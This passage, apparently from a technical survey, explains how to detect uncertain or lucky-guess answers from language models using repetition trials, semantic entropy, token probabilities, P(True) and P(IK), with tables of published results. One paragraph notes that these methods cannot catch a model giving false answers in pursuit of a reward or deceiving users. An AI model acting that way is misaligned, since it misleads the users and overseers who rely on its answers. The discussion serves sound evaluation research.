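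### How steadily models answer multiple-choice questions

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) measured steadiness in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, presented at the AAAI conference. They asked each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. A question counted as steady if the model chose the same option at least nine times. A steady question counted as right if that option was correct, and an unsteady one if the correct option was among the most frequent choices. The table gives some of their results on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per question.

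| Model | Temperature | Steady and right | Unsteady and right | Unsteady and wrong | Steady and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.3 | 43% | 18% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 1.0 | 10% | 47% | 43% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 7% | 14% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 21% | 29% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80% | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 78% | 2% | 4% | 16% |
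| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1.0 | 77% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

At temperature 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 61.6%, but it was consistently right on only 43% of the questions. So roughly a third of its correct answers came from questions on which its choice varied. These answers may be lucky guesses, though some may rest on partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two options.

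The larger models were much steadier. Llama-3.3-70B answered 94% of the questions steadily even at temperature 1, but it gave steady, wrong answers to 16% of all questions. Repeating the questions would flag very few of its answers. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that larger models may have seen some test questions during training, which would make their answers steadier than on new questions. They also tested only three models of this size, all released in 2024 or earlier.

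Overall accuracy gave little sign of the smaller models' instability. The base version of Llama-3-8B answered only 11% of questions steadily at temperature 1, but the standard deviation of its accuracy between runs was 0.6 percentage points. Over a large test, gains on some questions cancel losses on others. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models remain highly consistent at temperature 1, but it defines consistency as how little accuracy varies between runs. That measure cannot show whether a model gave the same answer to any one question each time.

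Higher temperatures made steady answers rarer, and on MMLU-Redux also more accurate. For the base Llama-3-8B, 81% of the steady answers were right at 0.3 and 94% at 1.0, as one would expect if a harder test of steadiness filters out weaker preferences. But on MedQA, a medical licensing test with five options per question, where the same model was weaker, its accuracy on steady questions fell from 53% to 41% over the same temperature range.

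On MedQA, the much older Llama-1-7B consistently gave the same answer to between 16% and 20% of questions, and essentially none of those answers were right, although blindly repeating one letter would have been right about a fifth of the time. The software may have counted repeated output with no valid choice as a consistent wrong answer. Anyone who automates the matching should read some raw responses before trusting a high agreement rate.

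Pinhanez and colleagues chose the nine-out-of-ten rule to represent a success rate of 99%. A model with that rate would pass 99.6% of the time, but passing does not show that a model has it, because nine matches in ten give a lower bound of only 61% on the true rate. An answer with a true rate of 80% would also pass 38% of the time, so the rule is better at clearing very steady answers than at catching moderately unsteady ones.

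### When agreement matches the chance of being right

When nobody has verified an answer, the agreement rate is most useful if it can serve as the probability that the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues studied when this works. For each question, they drew 50 samples at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's answer as the model's prediction and that group's share of the samples as its semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy across a set of questions.

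Calibration is surprising in a program trained only to predict the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. A miscalibrated model can lower this loss with a simple adjustment to its probabilities. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model puts 70% on its leading answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If the model moved 10 points of probability from the leading answer to the others, its loss on the choice between the leading answer and everything else would fall from 0.696 to 0.673.

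They also prove the converse, so a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when its loss can't be lowered by scaling its leading answers up or down based only on the leading answer's share. They call this condition local loss optimality. It is a modest requirement, because a model can meet it and still be ignorant of a great deal.

The next step is an assumption with only partial theoretical support. Training should find the improvements that are easy to learn, so a well-trained base model should have few of them left. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it must adjust its probabilities from the first word. This improvement is therefore easy to learn only if the model can predict how its answers will be divided before it writes any of them. That is plausible for the capital of France, but less so for a math problem whose answer emerges only after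 several steps of work.

The argument leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Post-training with rewards or human preferences may break the calibration, because this training no longer minimizes the same loss. Chain-of-thought answers may also break calibration, because the model cannot easily predict its final answer at the start.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The questions came from two math datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the math questions only, a chain of thought.

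Base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated in almost every setting when giving short or one-sentence answers. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This fits the theory, since a model that is often wrong can still be calibrated if its confidence is low enough to match. Many post-trained models were overconfident, meaning that their most common answers were right less often than those answers' share of the samples implied. Base models using chain of thought on math problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right but often made up a fairly small share of the samples, so anyone who took that share as the chance of being right would have doubted many correct answers.

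A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models suggests that the type of post-training affects calibration more than whether a model has had any. One was the base model, the second had been trained further to imitate example responses, and the third had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Imitation uses the same kind of loss as the original training, and the first two models were much better calibrated than the third.

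*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar loss of calibration from instruction tuning in general. Across six models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but calibration error by 13.1%. Using the chat template, the standard markup around a user's message, added another 2.7% to the error. However, the post-trained o1-preview was well calibrated in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, so post-training does not always have this effect. Post-training can also narrow a model's answers until nearly all samples agree, whether or not the model has a good basis for them.

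Both sets of tests scored only the most frequent answer to each question. An answer from a single query may be the second or third most common one, and even if the most frequent answers are well calibrated, an answer with a 20% share may not be right 20% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration across all possible answers is too much to expect in general. So the checker should look at which answer was most frequent, as well as how often the answer being checked came up.

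The questions also have to resemble what the model saw in training. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, because a model may have learned the popular error as the usual answer. When a question is ambiguous, samples can also differ because they answer different interpretations of it. Even so, *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that repetition across samples was much better calibrated on such questions than the probability the model assigned to its answer.

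Even a calibrated agreement rate can come from guessing. Suppose 40% of the players in an obscure football league are Brazilian, and a model that has learned only this fact answers "Brazilian" 40% of the time when asked for any player's nationality. If that is its most common answer, its agreement rate is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but every correct answer is a lucky guess.

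## Grouping answers by meaning and measuring their spread

The agreement rate depends on what counts as the same answer. Suppose the samples about the bridge include "1887", "It opened in 1887" and "The bridge opened to traffic in 1887". A program that compares exact strings counts this one answer as three, so it overstates the disagreement and may flag a date that the model gives every time. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to avoid this by measuring the spread over meanings instead of exact wordings.

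Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. It equals the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed, and is measured in nats. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. In an example from the paper, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, but 0.33 if the first two count as one answer with a probability of 0.9.

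### From samples to a score

An entailment model does the grouping. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and an entailment model is a program trained to judge whether this holds. Two answers count as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. "She was born in Vienna" entails "She was born in Austria", but the reverse does not hold, so these answers go into different clusters. The procedure has five steps:

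1. Draw several answers to the same prompt, typically ten, and record their token probabilities if the service provides them.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing cluster. Put the question in front of both answers, so that "Paris" reads as a claim about the capital of France.
3. If the two answers entail each other, add the new one to that cluster. If it matches no cluster, start a new one.
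4. Work out each cluster's probability.
5. Compute the entropy of the cluster probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues give two formulas for step 4. The probability-weighted version adds up the probabilities p(s) of the sampled answers s in cluster C and divides by the total for all the clusters:

P(C) = (sum of p(s) over the answers in C) / (sum of p(s) over all the answers).

Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. To correct for this, Farquhar and colleagues replace p(s) with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, though they admit that this has little theoretical justification. The count-based version needs no token probabilities. If n of the M samples are in cluster C, then

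P(C) = n / M.

In both versions, the semantic entropy is −Σ P(C) ln P(C), summed over the clusters.

Suppose that six of ten samples say the bridge opened in 1887, three say 1889 and one says 1891. The count-based probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. The entropy would be zero if all ten samples agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. For the weighted version, suppose the recorded probabilities add up to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 in the three clusters. Dividing by their total of 0.60 gives 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, so the entropy is 0.82 nats.

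The 2023 paper used an earlier estimate, which averages −ln P(C) over the clusters with equal weight. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 1.34 instead of 0.90, because the rarest answer counts as much as the most common one. Entropy values from the two papers are therefore not on the same scale, and a threshold chosen for one formula may not suit the other.

### A score for the question, not for the answer

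The 0.90 in the example is a score for the whole question, so a correct answer gets the same score whether it comes from the cluster of 6 or the cluster of 1. But a correct answer that the model gives only one time in ten is much more likely to be a lucky guess.

An answer can be a lucky guess even when the entropy is low. If nine samples give 1889 and one gives 1891, the entropy is only 0.33, and the model seems sure of the date. But if the correct date is 1891, an answer of 1891 is a lucky guess. To flag luck, a checker therefore also needs the share of samples in the same cluster as the original answer, which is the agreement rate with answers matched by meaning. This takes almost no extra computation, because the clusters already exist and the checker only has to find the one that contains the original answer.

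Entropy adds some information about the other answers. If six of ten samples give the same answer, its share is 60% whether or not the other four agree with each other. The entropy is 0.67 if those four agree and 1.23 if they are all different. A single alternative might mean that the model has learned two conflicting dates, while four different ones look more like guessing.

Entropy is also hard to compare between types of question. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question can score at most 0.69, below the 0.90 for the bridge. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore pass the guess but flag a date that the model gives six times in ten. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that yes-or-no questions generally had lower semantic entropy because they allow few meanings. The checker should set a separate threshold for each type of question, or compare the answer's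 share of the samples with the share expected from guessing.

Published tests rarely show the difference between scoring questions and scoring answers. Farquhar and colleagues measured accuracy on a separate answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1, and Kuhn and colleagues measured it on an answer found by searching for one with high probability. Answers chosen either way will usually belong to the largest cluster.

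### How well it separates right answers from wrong ones

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT base models of up to 30 billion parameters. They used 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. With ten samples per question from the largest model, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. This was a modest gain over entropy computed over exact wordings and corrected for length, which reached 0.80 and 0.75.

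Simply counting the clusters worked nearly as well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79. The samples formed 3.89 clusters on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. So even when the model was right, its samples sometimes formed more than one cluster. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but clustering errors could also have split answers that meant the same thing.

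Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on six post-trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, search queries, Wikipedia articles, biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in full sentences, without any supporting passage, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

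| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning instead of exact wording helped much more here than in the 2023 study, probably in part because a full sentence allows more ways of saying the same thing. The count-based formula performed about as well as the weighted one. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also compares the two formulas, using Falcon-7B-Instruct on the same five datasets. The weighted version's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83, and the two formulas differed by at most 0.013 on each dataset. A checker who can't see token probabilities can therefore use the count-based formula with little loss in performance.

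Some lucky guesses also count as detector errors in these figures. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to find confabulations, which are arbitrary and wrong. If a model guesses a date correctly but the entropy is high, the result counts as a false alarm, even though the high entropy correctly indicates that the answer was arbitrary.

Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not address errors a model has learned from its training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or false answers that a model gives in pursuit of a reward. A model can repeat such an answer in every sample, which gives an entropy of zero. Kuhn and colleagues warn that it offers no protection against deception. The method also does not distinguish a model's ignorance from a question that has many correct answers. A model that knows dozens of French cities will have a high entropy when asked to name one.

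### More recent comparisons

Later studies have produced a wider range of results. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.74 for semantic entropy on two datasets. On the first, the probability of the whole answer reached only 0.69. Semantic density, a newer measure, did slightly better on both, at 0.84 and 0.76. It scores an individual answer by how close the other samples are to it in meaning, so in principle it is better suited to finding lucky guesses than a score for the whole question.

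*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests models that accept images as well as text. On long, open-ended answers, methods that compare samples by meaning clearly outperformed those based on token probabilities, averaged over 12 models. Semantic entropy with ten samples took 11 times as much computation as a single answer. By contrast, *BEACON* (2026), which combines many signals into one detector, reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, although it was the most important of those signals.

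Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, changed the entropy formula to the negative logarithm of the sum of the squared cluster probabilities. For clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers, the squares add up to 0.46, the chance that two independent draws from those proportions have the same meaning, and the score is 0.78. They also adjusted the answer probabilities based on how unstable these were. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods in 116 experiments on models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. The score still applies to the question as a whole rather than to any single answer.

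In one test, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that semantic entropy was slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. The test took five samples per question from four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Cherif attributes the result to these small models tending to repeat common misconceptions when they were wrong but phrase correct answers in varied ways. The test was small, with 600 answers to 150 questions, and a third of the questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets misconceptions. The entailment model should have grouped correct answers that differed only in wording, so part of the reversal may be a clustering failure.

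### When the grouping goes wrong

If clustering separates answers that mean the same thing, a checker can mistake knowledge for a lucky guess. Merging answers that differ in meaning has the opposite effect and can make a lucky guess pass as knowledge.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labeled examples from each dataset. It was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. Errors can add up, though, because one question can require many comparisons. If ten samples all mean the same thing, the model has to match nine of them to the first. At 93% accuracy, with independent errors, it would get all nine right only about half the time. Real results should be better, because many samples use nearly identical wording. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical, accuracy fell to 61%.

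Extra detail is a common reason that compatible answers end up in separate clusters. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sample said 1998 and two said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the procedure put them in separate clusters and predicted a confabulation. Partial answers cause the same problem, as when one sample names both of a book's authors and another names only one.

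*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a more extreme case. A model asked for the capital of Australia correctly named Canberra in several samples but added invented details about its region and history. The entropy was near its maximum even though almost all the samples agreed on the city. The entailment model was working correctly, since "Canberra" does not entail any of those details. The solution was to extract a short answer from each sample and cluster only those answers.

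*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) measures this effect on a larger scale. For each of 1,000 search questions, it pairs the shortest correct answer among 20 samples with the longest. One pair is "Charles Darwin" and a sentence that also gives the year he published *The Origin of Species*. The entailment model's average score for the pairs was 0.291 on a scale from 0 to 1, although both answers in every pair were correct. The pairs are deliberately extreme, so this is not an error rate for ordinary samples.

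A looser rule can reduce splitting. In some of their tests, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as matching if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This groups "1998" with "1 October 1998", but a vague answer can also bring conflicting answers into the same cluster. For example, "the late 1880s" is compatible with both 1887 and 1889. If it comes first, the procedure compares both dates with it and puts all three answers in one cluster, giving an entropy of zero. If "1887" comes first, "1889" starts its own cluster. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their stricter rule can also depend on sample order, because entailment models make mistakes, though they saw no noticeable problem in practice.

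For short answers, comparing standardized text may work better than using an entailment model. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compares the two approaches on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Switching from text comparison to a small entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, and 8% of the 200 merged pairs it audited were clearly wrong. A stronger entailment model might do better. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for their sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. But when the answer is a name, date or number, the checker can ask for that alone and avoid most of the problem.

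The input format also matters. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, labeling the texts "Question" and "Answer" before passing them to the entailment model made it reject even nearly identical pairs. Kuhn and colleagues simply placed the question in front of each answer. A checker should read the clusters for a few dozen questions before trusting any scores.

Long answers need a different procedure. Two biographies of the same person may differ because one starts with family and the other with work, even if the model knows all the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim would answer, then gave three new answers to each question. They computed the entropy of those three answers plus the original claim and averaged it over the six questions.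 This average separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim.

Entropy does not score the original claim, even when that claim is added to the samples. If the three new answers agree with each other but not with the claim, the clusters have sizes 3 and 1, and the entropy is 0.56. The sizes and entropy are the same if the claim agrees with two of the new answers and the third differs. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, and ten refusals would form a single cluster with zero entropy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assigned the maximum entropy whenever more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

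Grouping by entailment may also work less well in other languages, because the entailment model that Kuhn and colleagues used learned from English sentence pairs. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu without using entailment. They used a program trained on many languages to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped answers whose lists were similar enough. Native speakers helped choose the similarity cutoff.

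On questions about capitals, the four models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to between about 26% and 32% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In percentage points, the AUROC of semantic entropy changed by only about a fifth to a quarter as much. This suggests that the spread of answers remains informative in languages where a model knows less. These figures do not measure how often an entailment model would group answers correctly in those languages.

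### Estimating entropy from fewer samples

Generating the samples takes most of the compute. Ten samples require at most 45 comparisons, and the entailment model is much smaller than most of the models it checks. But drawing fewer samples makes the count-based entropy too low on average, because some possible meanings don't come up. If a model has ten equally likely answers, the true entropy is 2.30, but the count-based estimate averages about 1.77 with ten samples and 1.35 with five. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tests corrections for this bias by comparing estimates from ten samples with an entropy computed from 100, and *SENECA* (2026) proposes another correction.

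Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian method to estimate entropy. It starts with a range of possible distributions, updates their plausibility as samples arrive, and averages the entropy over those that remain plausible. Suppose a question has two possible meanings, and every split of probability between them is equally plausible at first. After two matching samples, the count-based entropy is zero, but the Bayesian estimate is 0.46 because two matches are weak evidence. After ten matching samples, the Bayesian estimate falls to 0.25.

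The method also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. A cluster's true probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of its different wordings sampled so far. If the first sample has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together have at most 0.05. With only two possible meanings, the entropy then can't exceed 0.20, so even one sample can give a useful estimate. Because the number of possible meanings is usually unknown, Ciosek and colleagues estimated its distribution from 200 training questions per dataset.

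The tests covered three post-trained models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on four datasets. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the method's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.75 with two samples, compared with 0.68 for the count-based formula. With five samples, the figures were 0.78 and 0.76, so the advantage shrinks quickly with more samples. The method can also keep sampling until the entropy estimate is precise enough, which gives harder questions more samples. In this form, it matched the AUROC of the older approach with 59% as many samples.

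Using fewer samples is less helpful for finding lucky guesses. Two samples may give a good estimate of a question's entropy, but they give little information about how often the model would repeat a particular answer. If neither sample matches the original answer, the model could still give that answer up to about 78% of the time, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

### Predicting entropy without resampling

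Kossen and colleagues removed the need for extra samples when checking a new question. They used a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict from the model's hidden states whether its semantic entropy is high or low. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each token.

To train the probe, they recorded the hidden state for each question's greedy answer, sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and computed their count-based entropy. They then split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that made the entropy values within each group as uniform as possible. The probe learned to predict a question's group from the hidden state. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can use any suitable collection of questions.

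The probes predicted the entropy group with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. These figures don't measure how well the probes predicted whether answers were right. The highest ones may also be misleading, because a probe could do well on the biomedical questions just by recognizing yes-or-no questions.

A further experiment suggests that the probes were detecting more than the type of question. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with such passages.

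Kossen and colleagues also compared these probes with probes trained on whether answers were correct. The two kinds separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well on the types of question used in training. On new types, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 2.2 to 10.5 percentage points, averaged over datasets for each model. Neither kind matched semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

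The probes worked almost as well when they read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model started answering. A system could use this early prediction to decline a question or look up the answer before responding. But the prediction is the same for every answer the model might give, so it can't distinguish a lucky answer from one the model gives reliably.

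## Reading the probabilities of the words in the answer

Resampling estimates how often a model would repeat an answer by generating many more. But the model computes a probability for every token as it writes, so a checker who can see those probabilities gets some of the same information from the first answer alone.

### From token probabilities to one score

Suppose a model writes a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. Multiplying them gives 0.68, the probability of the whole answer. At temperature 1, about 68 samples in 100 would consist of exactly these tokens. If the answer can be worded only one way, an agreement rate estimates this same probability, but with sampling error.

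The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. A sentence of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.97, has a product of only 0.40. Length normalization corrects for this by using the geometric mean, as in semantic entropy. For the three tokens in the first example, the geometric mean is 0.88. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged over tokens because harder programming problems need longer answers, so a total would have partly measured length.

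Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about the token that matters most. Suppose a model names sotorasib's target, KRAS G12C, in five tokens. It gives each of the first four a probability of 0.99 and the last, the "C" that distinguishes G12C from G12D, a probability of 0.55. The whole answer has a probability of 0.53, but the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.88, which hides the model's uncertainty about the mutation. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that length normalization can introduce a new bias. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes an alternative that gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the answer's meaning.

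To look for lucky guesses, one can also check the probability of just the token that determines the answer. This is usually the first token if the model replies with a single name or letter. In "The bridge opened in 1887", the first token has nothing to do with the date, which is another reason to ask for the date alone.

Two further numbers describe the alternatives at each token. The probability gap is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and token entropy measures how widely probability is spread over all possible next tokens. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.80 and two others have 0.15 and 0.05. The gap is 0.65 and the entropy is 0.61 nats. If the remaining 0.20 is instead spread evenly over 20 tokens, the gap rises to 0.79, which suggests more certainty, but the entropy rises to 1.10 nats, which suggests less. A gap near zero at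 the token that decides the answer is a clear warning that a correct answer may be lucky, because a slightly different draw would have changed it.

### Doubt about the fact and doubt about the wording

An answer may have a low probability only because there are several ways to say the same thing. In an example from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), a model assessing a patient gives a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", which mean the same thing. After an equivalent rewording of the prompt, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. Their combined probability is 0.60 both times, but someone who checks only "urgent review" would see its probability fall by more than half and might mistake a steady judgment for a guess.

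Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and measured the entropy over exact wordings. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this entropy became a worse guide to what a model could solve as models got larger. The larger models solved harder problems but often wrote a variety of correct programs.

A guess can also look certain. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* that when a word is split into several tokens, models are more certain of the later tokens than of the first. The first token helps select the word, and the rest mostly complete its spelling. A guessed surname could therefore contain one doubtful token and three near-certain ones, and have a high average. Models were also more certain of digits, punctuation and mathematical symbols than of ordinary words, so a response can look more certain because of its format.

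Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this, because the model can answer with a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration when the model chose a letter than when it had to write out the option. But a letter's probability only shows how that option compares with the others listed, so a model may put a high probability on B because the other options look worse, without knowing that B is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely.

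Using letters as answers also introduces option bias, where the model favors a letter regardless of the option it labels. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and always puts 0.55 on A and 0.15 on each of the other three letters. If A happens to be correct, the lucky guess looks like a moderately confident answer. Asking again with the options in a different order helps correct for this. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) averages each option's probability over the orderings. In this example, four rotations that put every option in every position once would bring all the averages to 0.25, showing that the model was guessing.

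### Hard questions and wrong answers

A score can identify which questions a model often gets wrong without identifying which answers to them are right. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model answers two questions ten times each and gets nine answers right on the first and one right on the second. A signal scores every answer to the first question 1 and every answer to the second 0. Its AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question.

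They then tested five models that reason before answering, on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond. The table shows two of their measures, averaged over each response. The first is the gap in log probability between the top token and the twentieth, rather than between the top two. The middle column gives the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often has the higher average score.

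| Measure | Ranking questions by success rate | Right against wrong answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from first to twentieth token | 0.740 | 0.615 |
| Log probability of the top token | 0.659 | 0.528 |

On the graded view, the middle column is closer to a test of luck than most published figures, because it measures how well a signal ranks questions by the model's success rate. However, the scores are averaged over many responses, and a checker usually has only one. Part of the result also comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. The 0.740 falls to 0.666 on the two-thirds of cases with both correct and incorrect answers.

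Most of the information that the probabilities contain about a question's difficulty is in the first 1,000 tokens of the response. The signal about whether a particular answer is right is weaker and concentrated near the end. Scoring only the tokens of the final answer raised the AUROC within questions to just 0.633.

### Asking whether the answer is true

P(True) handles differences in wording by turning the check into a question with two possible answers. In the version that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the model first answers a question. A second prompt then presents the question and the proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". A short and a long wording of the same fact should get similar scores, since the model is evaluating the claim instead of reproducing the words.

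The tests covered base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, math word problems and programming. Without worked examples, the largest model's scores separated right answers from wrong ones but were poorly calibrated, often staying close to 50%. With 20 examples, the scores were reasonably well calibrated. Answers that scored above 50% were correct much more often than answers overall, and this difference grew with model size.

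Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Showing a model five of its own samples before asking about one of them improved its judgment on short questions. In one prompt, the samples for a question about the third US president were James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, and the model had to judge whether Monroe was correct. Some of the improvement may come from the agreement rate, because the samples show which answers recur.

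Later results for P(True) are mixed. Farquhar and colleagues found that it did less well than semantic entropy. *The Origins of Stochasticity* reports an AUROC of 0.65 for P(True) in one setting but 0.37 in another, where correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True) with the length-normalized probability of the chosen option. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. The results on TruthfulQA were much less favorable.

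| Model | Length-normalized probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 |

Asking the 1.5-billion-parameter model to audit the answer, instead of asking whether it was correct, raised its score from 0.548 to 0.620. The large gain on ARC-Challenge is also partly due to a weak baseline, since 0.555 is barely better than chance. Phalod found that the probability without length normalization was often the better choice in practice, and it needs no second prompt.

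*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user supplies it. Models may also defer to a user's opinion, so a neutral label such as "proposed answer" seems safest. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that models acting as judges are sensitive to the order of the options, which is a reason to repeat the check with "True" and "False" swapped.

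All these tests measure how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones. How P(True) relates to luck is less clear, because a model can recognize a fact that it rarely produces. If a model writes "1887" in only one sample out of ten but then gives that date a P(True) of 0.9, it may know the date but seldom retrieve it, or it may be overrating a guess, and either way the user was lucky to get the date.

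### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), or "probability that I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly, made before it has written anything. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and marked each one right or wrong. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share that were right. This share is the model's success rate on the question, so P(IK) is closer to the graded definition of knowing than P(True) is.

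The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model. They measure how well P(IK) separated questions the model answered correctly in more than half of its samples from all other questions.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
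| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The four training tasks did not include the math word problems, so both figures in that row show performance on an unfamiliar task. Calibration was often poor on such tasks. But P(IK) changed sensibly when the prompt included new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

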